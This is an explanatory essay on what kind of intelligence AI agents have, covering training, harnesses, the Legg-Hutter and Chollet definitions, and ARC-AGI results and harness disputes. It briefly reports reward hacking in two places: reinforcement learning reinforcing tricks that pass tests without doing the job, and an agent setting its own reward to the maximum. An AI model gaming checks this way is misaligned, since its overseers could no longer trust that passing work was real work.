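# What kind of intelligence AI systems that learn, plan and act have, and how to characterise it

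## How these systems learn, plan and act, and what is being asked about them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do what takes intelligence in people and animals, such as recognising a face, holding a conversation or finding a way across a room. The name spread after a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Müller, in *Philosophy of AI*, distinguishes two ways people have used the name since then. One is for a research programme to build computer-based agents that have intelligence. The other is for a set of computer-science methods for perception, modelling, planning and action, which people can use without claiming that anything in the machine is intelligent.

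That modest position has become harder to hold. The leading systems of late 2026 write software for days at a time and operate ordinary computer programs through the screen. Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the September press briefing for one of them by welcoming his audience to the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Whether such claims are right depends partly on what "intelligence" means and partly on what these systems do, which is easier to describe.

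### From prediction to reasoning

A *model* is a trained neural network without the software around it. The network is in effect a very long formula that combines input numbers with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*, to produce output numbers. In a language model, the input is text that software has cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that could come next.

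Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes that token more probable. The penalty on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the right token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Raising e to the average penalty gives the *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. This measure is still in use. The commentator thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (models that have had only this first stage of training) over time and suggested it as a gauge of progress. The same process handles images, which are divided into small patches and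 turned into lists of numbers. A model that trains on captioned pictures learns to predict the words from the picture, and some models also learn to predict the picture from the words.

Many tokens can be predicted with only shallow processing, but others are easier to predict with the ability to do the underlying task. A system that can add will predict the last line of a worked sum better than one that only knows what sums look like, and training pushes the weights towards whatever lowers the penalty for poor predictions. How far this produces real competence rather than a good imitation of it is one of the oldest disputes about these systems.

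A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably finish tasks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of helpful answers and then by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Scoring is easiest where a program can check the result, as with a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that comes with tests. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and two pass and score 1 each while the rest score 0, giving an average of 0.25. In one common family of methods, training then raises the probability of every token in the two passing attempts in proportion to 0.75 (their score minus the average) and lowers the probability of the tokens in the failing attempts in proportion to 0.25. This is crude, because a passing attempt may contain useless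 steps that get the same credit as the useful ones. Over very many tasks, however, the useful steps appear in passing attempts more often, so training reinforces them.

Training of this kind strengthens whatever behaviour passes the check, including tricks that satisfy the tests without doing the job. It is also much easier to check code and mathematics than tactful advice or a well-judged essay, which is one reason to expect uneven abilities.

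Reinforcement learning has also made models much better at writing out intermediate working before they answer. The network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, so longer working gives it more computation, and it can use what it has already written to produce later tokens. A model can write down a plan, try it, run into a contradiction and start again. The written working is not necessarily a faithful record of everything that went on in the network. Models trained to work this way are called *reasoning models*, and OpenAI says in *The demand for frontier intelligence* that they have been at the core of capability gains over the past two years. In some current models, users can no longer turn the working off.

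### One software fault, from report to repair

A model alone turns an input into an output and stops. Developers surround it with a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness composes the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, keeps track of the state of the work, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each turn. Model and harness together make an *agent*, a system that takes in information about an environment and acts on it over many steps towards a goal. This is a working definition, because *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the field has no standard one. The *environment*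 is whatever the agent observes and acts on, such as a game, a computer or a room.

Suppose a small hotel's booking program shows a room as free on 31 March although a guest has booked it. The owner types the complaint into a coding agent. The harness sends the model the complaint, some standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call to search the files, open a file, edit a file or run a command.

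The model first reasons that the fault may be in the calendar display or in the code that lists the days of a month, and that it makes sense to reproduce the fault before changing any code. This output ends with a request to run a short test that books 31 March and then checks whether the room is free. The harness runs the test and adds the result ("free") to the model's next input. The model then requests the display code, which is sound, and its next passage of reasoning no longer treats the display as a possible cause. It requests the date code and finds the fault there: the list of days leaves out the last day of the month.

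The model requests an edit of a few characters and then a run of all the project's tests. The new test passes, but an old one fails because the monthly report had been adding a day to make up for the missing one and now counts 32 days in March. The model requests a second edit to remove the extra day. Every test then passes, and the model writes a short summary for the owner. That output contains no tool request, so the harness ends the loop.

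The *planning* in this episode is in the written reasoning, and it changes when the display code turns out not to be the cause of the fault. The *acting* is in the tool calls, most of which only gather information, while two alter the program. The *learning* is harder to place. The agent's habit of reproducing a fault before repairing it came from training. Its discovery about the monthly report came during the run and changed what it did next, but did not change its weights.

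Much longer runs repeat the same loop many times. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an engineer at Anthropic asked the company's Fable 5.2 model to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (further agents, each with a part of the job) that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. This account comes from the company, and the prototype is far from an operating system that anyone would depend on, but the example does show how much the arrangement around a model contributes to what gets done.

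A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Lassiter and Bent describe existing agent benchmarks for code, websites, operating systems, phones, scientific work and games. An agent's score on a benchmark reflects both the model and the harness. A product name can also mislead people about which model is being tested. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a question about cybersecurity, an older model answers instead, so a test of Fable on such questions would partly measure the older model.

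### Where the learning happens

People say that these systems "learn" in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Training changes a model's weights, which affects everything the model does afterwards. It is slow and expensive, and for the main commercial models it ends before the public starts using them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 9 November, so its weights reflect nothing that happened in October 2026.

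When a model adapts within a context, its weights don't change. The *context* is all the text and images that the model takes in at one time, including its own earlier output, and Fable 5.2's can hold a million tokens. A model given a page of rules for an invented card game can often play it passably, and a model shown a failed test makes a different edit next time. These adaptations are lost when the context is gone. Van Duijn and colleagues see the field's emphasis shifting from learning during training to learning while the model is in use.

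Notes carry information from one session to the next. At the end of the hotel repair, the harness might save a line in a file: "lists of days now include the last day of the month; do not add one in reports". A week later it places that line in a fresh context, and the agent avoids the mistake. Because the lesson is stored in the file, it is lost if someone deletes the file, and another company's model can use it if given the file.

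This last case shows why it matters whether one is judging a model or an agent. The agent, which includes the file, has learned something about this hotel's software, although the model itself has learned nothing since its release. People keep notebooks too, but a programmer who repairs the fault also becomes a little more suspicious of date code everywhere. The agent gets that benefit only if the note is general enough and the harness retrieves it at the right moment.

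### A chess program and a robot

Learning, planning and acting don't always occur together. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned very well but learned very little. Its program contained the rules of chess, which it used to generate the legal moves from the current position, the possible replies, and the replies to those. It scored the positions at the end of each sequence with a formula that its engineers had largely built by hand, then chose the move with the best worst-case score. Later programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned how to score positions by playing against themselves, but they still searched through future positions, and each trained network played only one type of game.

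Such a program can plan exactly because it can calculate what any move will do. The coding agent cannot simulate the hotel's software in this way, so it could not be sure that the monthly report would break until it ran the tests. Its plans are rougher than Deep Blue's, but it can plan in situations where nobody has written down the rules.

A robot controlled by a learned model differs from both. The model takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and it produces motor commands many times a second. It has typically learned from recordings of people steering robots through similar tasks. The model has little time to write out reasoning between commands, so some designs add a slower language model to break the job into steps. Mistakes are also much harder to reverse, since the robot can't undo breaking a cup the way the coding agent can undo an edit and rerun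 the tests.

### The leading systems in December 2026

Most of the current flagship models came out within ten days of each other. TecAdmin dates Anthropic's release to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max to 16 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI recommends Astra for the hardest projects (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and Google describes Carbon as its most powerful model (*The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026).

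Which of them is ahead depends on who is measuring and whether they measure intelligence, usefulness or popularity. On Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote, Carbon led the overall table in the last full week of November with 1527 points, and Fable 5.2 came eighth with 1502. In the table for building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first and Carbon fourth. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), cautions that these votes record preferences and do not test ability. In Anthropic's own comparison, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable leads on both coding benchmarks but trails Carbon on a benchmark of business workflows, by 51.4% to 53.9%. That comparison includes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current model. Thezvi thinks the current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the intelligence but has become less useful in many ways, and he still does most of his work with an older and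 cheaper Anthropic model, Opus 5.5.

### Three questions

People who argue about these systems tend to conflate three questions: whether a system is intelligent, how general its intelligence is, and how similar it is to human intelligence.

Müller gives an example that helps distinguish intelligence from generality. A fly trying to reach the light bumps into a window again and again. A cobra tries to get round the obstacle, a cat may remember it from last time and take another path, a chimpanzee might see that a stone would break the glass, and a human might look for the key. We can rank these responses to a single obstacle as more or less intelligent before asking how general each one's abilities are, that is, how it would manage with other problems. Similarly, someone can grant that Deep Blue played chess intelligently (not everyone does) while agreeing that it could do nothing else.

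Likeness to humans is a separate property. A psychologist's program that reproduces the errors people make in recalling lists of words may closely resemble human memory and have no other ability. A system that learned from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and that fails where no person would, could be very general and still quite unlike us. So a blunder that no child would make is good evidence that a system is unlike a child. It takes more argument to show that the system is not intelligent, and just as much to show that its intelligence is general when it proves a hard theorem.

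Intelligence concerns what a system can do and how it does it, whereas consciousness concerns whether the system has experiences. An animal may feel pain yet be unable to solve any problem we set it, and solving a problem does not by definition require feeling anything. A conclusion about one therefore does not settle the other without further argument.

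## Intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

Psychologists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared many of them and repeatedly found the same few elements: an individual deals with surroundings it does not fully know, succeeds or fails at something, and does better by learning. They condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Much later work, including that of the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, starts from this definition or a similar one.

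The definition doesn't mention reasoning, memory, language or anything else that may go on inside the agent. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they accept that a machine could achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack. The definition can therefore cover a dog, a person or a program, and it makes intelligence a matter of degree.

### From the sentence to a formula

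To make the sentence exact, Legg and Hutter let the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and a right guess earns a reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good agent switches to it after enough rounds. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out what to do from the rewards.

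An agent's *universal intelligence* is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
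- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over chance events.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Its name is *Kolmogorov complexity*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of description.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour short descriptions because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

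Suppose there were only three environments, a coin game, a maze and a card game, with shortest descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits. (Real descriptions are far longer, but the arithmetic is the same.) Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist plays the coin game perfectly and earns 1.0 there, but only 0.2 in each of the others. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three. The specialist's score is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.575, and the generalist's is 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. The specialist scores higher because the coin game has the shortest description and therefore the largest weight.

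### The choice of description language

The length of a description depends on the language the program is written in. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze in very few bits. Suppose a second language describes the coin game in 3 bits, the maze in 1 and the card game in 2.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight in first language | Weight in second language |
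|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total score, specialist | | | 0.575 | 0.275 |
| Total score, generalist | | | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The generalist now leads by 0.525 to 0.275, although neither agent has changed in any way.

A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. A program in one language will run in another if a translator is added in front, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator. A difference of a hundred bits is trivial for a string of a million bits, but in the Legg-Hutter formula description length appears in an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. In the example, no description changed by more than two bits.

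Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the score can depend on the choice of language, though Hutter had helped to devise the measure. Their main target was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by its description length and by what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but by construction it gets the highest possible score when the agent and the score use the same language. One can, however, define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some language gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. If the score uses that language and AIXI keeps its original one, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins differently scores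 at least 0.999. By a related construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already conceded that a change of language could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if one kept to simple languages, but they did not prove this. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their trap languages are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say precisely what makes a language natural. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to derive a ranking from how easily each idealised computer can simulate the others, but the equations have no solution. One could require a short translator to and from a trusted language, but someone would still have to choose the trusted language. A loose limit on the translator's length would also exclude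 little, because in the trap language every ordinary environment keeps a thousandth of its old weight, which is equivalent to lengthening each description by about ten bits.

Bill Hibbard proposed excluding all environments below some level of complexity, so that a few very short programs could not dominate. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) accept that this reduces the dependence on language, but point out that it is unclear where to set the threshold and that testing very weak systems requires the simple environments.

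Without weights, one agent can be called better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the example, this rule ranks neither the specialist nor the generalist above the other. Leike and Hutter proved that, over all computable environments, it ranks no agent above any other. For any two agents that behave differently, one can build an environment that leads up to the point where their actions diverge, then gives one the maximum reward forever and the other none. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the weights.

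*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. This division seems reasonable, because the informal definition doesn't need any particular weights, whereas a numerical score is meaningful only if its language or set of weights is stated. A ranking that holds under several sensible choices of weights deserves more trust than one that holds under only one.

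### Computability, hostile environments and reward

Even with the language settled, no program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce the right output. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition, but they distinguish a definition from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical checks. Similarly, a tester could replace K with a computable measure such as Levin's complexity, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps then counts as 30.

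Another objection is that no agent can do well everywhere, since some environments give no reward whatever the agent does, and in others sensible behaviour leads to bad results. Legg and Hutter give an example themselves. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player is saying yes, but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. The formula averages over environments, so one unlucky environment lowers a good agent's score only a little.

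The "No Free Lunch" theorem makes the objection more general. Roughly, if all possible problems count equally, every method does equally well on average. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that their formula does not count all environments equally. But this means that an agent can be better than others only relative to the chosen weights, which are an assumption about which environments matter.

Reward may also fail to capture what an intelligent being does. Legg and Hutter chose it because it lets a tester set a goal without using language, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats. They admit that in people the source of reward is internal, and that a more accurate framework would put a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They also note that an agent that controlled its own reward could simply set it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

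A low score may reflect indifference to the reward rather than a lack of ability. A mathematician who found the coin game dull and thought about topology instead would score badly. Leike and Hutter note that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns the best possible reward-seeker into the best possible reward-avoider. Getting the lowest possible score therefore takes as much ability as getting the highest. Legg and Hutter would answer that intelligence never directed at any objective is unobservable and has no practical consequence, but a perfect reward-avoider does have an objective, which is to avoid the tester's reward. Treating the score as a measure of intelligence assumes that the agent is trying to get the reward.

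### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to turn the definition into a single test for apes, people and programs. Hernández-Orallo had already devised the C-test, a set of letter series graded by a computable measure of complexity. An easy item is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. People's scores on it correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well as humans on IQ tests. Completing a series also requires no acting or planning, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned to interactive environments.

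They found that the Legg-Hutter weights were badly suited to testing. About 16 environments, with descriptions of four bits or fewer, would account for about 95% of the total weight. Nearly the whole score would therefore come from trivial patterns, and a highly intelligent agent that was careless with simple tasks would score badly. Many short programs also describe environments that are useless for telling agents apart, such as one that always returns the same observation and reward.

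Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made several changes:

- A tester uses a finite sample of environments and a limited number of turns in each.
- At every point in an environment, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a set number of turns. This excludes dead ends, where nothing the agent does matters any more.
- The complexity of an environment includes the longest time it takes to respond, so that a session cannot stall on a short but very slow program.
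- Scores need calibrating so that random behaviour earns the same however long the session lasts. If rewards are always positive and simply add up, even a random agent's total keeps rising.

The test also adapts its difficulty to the subject. Simple environments don't separate strong agents, and in complex ones even a strong agent needs many turns to do better than chance, so a fixed selection wastes time on environments that are too easy or too hard. It is called an *anytime* test because the tester can stop at any moment and have an approximate score, which becomes more accurate the longer the session runs. The reward can be anything that keeps the subject interested, such as a banana for an ape.

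The anYnt project followed, and its web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, expressed the hope that science would some day measure apes, humans and machines in a universal and practical way. The project built a prototype test and used it to compare AI algorithms with people, but the results were disappointing. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) reports that they indicate the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", though they do not show that it fails to be universal. The same paper separates the task, which must be identical for everyone, from the interface, which testers have to adapt to each kind of subject. It suggests asking which tasks a universal test can measure, instead of whether universal tests are possible. Meanwhile, Legg worked with Joel Veness on a test that estimates the original score, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence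 Measure* (2011). Neither effort produced a standard test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the anytime test among many proposals and finds that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) keeps a more modest form of this idea. It proposes dropping "intelligence" from evaluation and measuring *generality* instead, which it first defines as a model's expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. This is the Legg-Hutter formula without Kolmogorov complexity, so the result now depends on the choice of distribution, as it previously depended on the choice of description language. The paper also warns that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. It therefore plots success against difficulty and counts a system as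 more general the more tightly its successes cluster at the easy end before falling away. This shows little about how difficult a task the system can handle. A system that could do only the very easiest tasks would count as highly general, so a separate measure of ability is also needed.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a language-model agent

A thermostat switches the heating on or off according to the temperature. This works well in a normal house, so the thermostat has some intelligence under the Legg-Hutter definition. But if the system were wired backwards, so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would keep making a cold room colder. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learner that would do better. It keeps a table of the reward that followed each action after each observation. It then picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise.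 After a few hours it would have learned that "on" cools the room. The definition therefore places the thermostat near the bottom of the scale, which some people will find sensible and others too generous.

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, below the same table-keeping learner. Deep Blue would fail to exploit even trivial regularities outside chess, and chess has a small weight. If the shortest program for chess takes 500 bits, perfect play adds at most 2^(−500) to the score, a decimal with 150 zeros after the point. This ranking is plausible as a judgement of generality, but the same arithmetic applies to nearly everything people are good at, because a program that simulated a hospital ward or a courtroom would be enormously longer than one for chess. Nurses and barristers would get their scores almost entirely from how they handled tiny puzzles. Legg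 and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. Whatever makes someone good in a hospital may also help with puzzles, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

A current language-model agent does far better than Deep Blue on the informal definition. It can repair software, solve mathematical problems and operate programs it has not used before. People can give it a new goal in a sentence. Legg and Hutter thought it too much to assume that agents in general could be instructed this way. What the agent learns from its context during a task also counts, even though the model's weights stay fixed, because the formula defines an agent as a rule that chooses each action based on the whole history so far.

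Nobody has tested such agents on a large sample of environments weighted by description length, so their scores on the formal measure are unknown. The closest existing test is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the agent gets no instructions and has to infer the goal. The results AGI Society collected for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra include 62.7% on this benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The π in the formula therefore has to stand for the model and harness together. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not on a common scale, but they show how much a single average would depend on the mix of tasks.

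The formula also leaves out how an agent acquired its abilities. Legg and Hutter exclude computing resources on purpose, arguing that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns quickly during the test scores higher because it starts collecting rewards sooner. But the score is not adjusted for earlier practice, so an agent that has practised on millions of similar environments can tie with one that has never seen anything like them. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measures of this kind because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough data.

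## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet, a software engineer then best known for the programming library Keras, set out this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is a product of intelligence but a poor measure of it, because there are other ways to produce skill. Engineers can write a skill in by hand, as IBM's did for much of Deep Blue, or give a system so much practice that it rarely meets an unfamiliar situation. AlphaZero learned chess from tens of millions of games against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. If someone changed how the knight moves, a good human player would adjust within a few games, but AlphaZero would need another long round of training. Deep Blue's engineers would have to adapt it themselves, so most of the intelligence behind the adjustment would be theirs.

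Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. A heavily practised agent and a newcomer can have the same Legg-Hutter score, but their skill-acquisition efficiency would differ.

### The formula and two learners

For a single task, Chollet's measure comes to roughly this:

intelligence = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

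The full version averages the result over the courses of practice a learner might have and over all the tasks in a stated range, weighting each task by its importance.

- *Skill* is the standard the learner has to reach. A learner that never reaches it gets no credit at that level.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the solution that practice leaves open. It is 0 if a program that has merely mastered the practice material can already do the real task.
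- *Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner has before it starts.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that the learner gets from practice and did not already have, again as a share of the solution.

Description length measures the last three, as it measured environments in the Legg-Hutter formula. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain board game well takes 1,000 bits. Ana and Ben both start with 100 of those bits, such as the idea that players take turns. The practice games cover 400 bits, including those 100. The final match is on a larger board, and the players have to work out the other 600 bits themselves. Ana learns the remaining 300 bits from practice in one pass. Ben forgets them twice and has to go through them three times, so he takes in 900 bits. Both end up playing equally well.

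| | Ana | Ben | Program with the solution built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Score | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ana scores two and a half times as high as Ben for the same skill. But in the last column, a program that has learned nothing ties with Ben, because the formula penalises built-in knowledge without requiring any learning. To avoid this problem, Chollet proposes testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen, so that nobody can build the solution in.

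No one can compute these quantities exactly, because they are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, and their values depend on the choice of language, as its values do. Chollet proposed a practical test that keeps priors and practice roughly equal for everyone, so that differences in score come mainly from the learner.

### Coloured grids

The first version of that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the paper in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. In one task, the inputs contain green outlines on a black background. In the outputs, closed outlines are filled with yellow and outlines with a gap stay empty. Solving this task requires the idea of inside and outside but no school knowledge. Chollet restricted all the tasks to *core knowledge*, the basic assumptions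 about objects, space and agents that some developmental psychologists think infants share.

ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grid format, but its tasks take more steps to solve. A task might have a key along one edge, with a red shape that has one hole and a blue shape that has two. The solver has to realise that the number of holes determines the colour, and then colour every grey shape to match. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its launch paper for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people took on average about 30 seconds to solve a task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

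AI systems did poorly on both versions of the test at first. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that didn't write out their reasoning also did poorly. Scores jumped with the arrival of reasoning models, and Chollet's foundation considers that jump the first sign of real adaptation to novelty. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

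The foundation itself doubts that these scores measure what the tests were built to measure. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers with a program, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. This can raise scores without anyone having seen the hidden tasks, because the practice puzzles are similar to them. *ARC-AGI-3* offers one piece of evidence that something like this had happened, by accident or design. The test presents colours as numbers without explaining the code, yet Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning. This shows that the model was familiar with the puzzles, but not how much that familiarity contributed to its score.

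### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The picture changes only after the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

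One game, tu93, is a maze. A newcomer might press each key once, notice that one small block moves, and guess that it is the player's piece. By moving it around, they would learn which cells are walls and what ends the level. The game then adds guards, which introduce rules for combat, and moving patrols, which make timing matter. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, so a player who finished the first level by luck will soon be stuck.

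The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level a system finishes, testers divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result, which gives blind trial and error almost no credit. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the baseline can raise a level's score to 115% at most. Later levels count more, and a system that finishes only the first three of five levels can't score above 40% for the game.

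The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. Ten members of the public in San Francisco tried each game once, with no preparation. ARC Prize says that humans solve 100% of the games, but this describes people as a group. A game qualified if at least two of its ten players completed it, and many attempts failed.

### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

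| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official prompt, no added tools | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official prompt, no added tools | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first figure has changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the time, 0.37%, against a baseline set by the second-best of the ten players. With an easier baseline set by the median player, Opus 4.6 moved into first place.

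The two September results come from the same model on the same 55 hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses long histories to fit the context. Neither harness supplies the rules of a game.

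Retaining earlier reasoning improved Astra's score more than additional reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting with no extra reasoning, far above its best result on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to repeat reasoning it had already done.

This dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows Sol finishing all six levels of one game once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its history. No model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the improved score at 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling in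 OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer are fair, but that a harness made for the benchmark is not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that headlines putting Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% compared results from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW's own coverage had done the same.

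The foundation had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. Researchers at Duke University developed one on a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Whether a fair test should cover the model or the whole system is a question for the comparison with people.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has passed human parity by this measure, and admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

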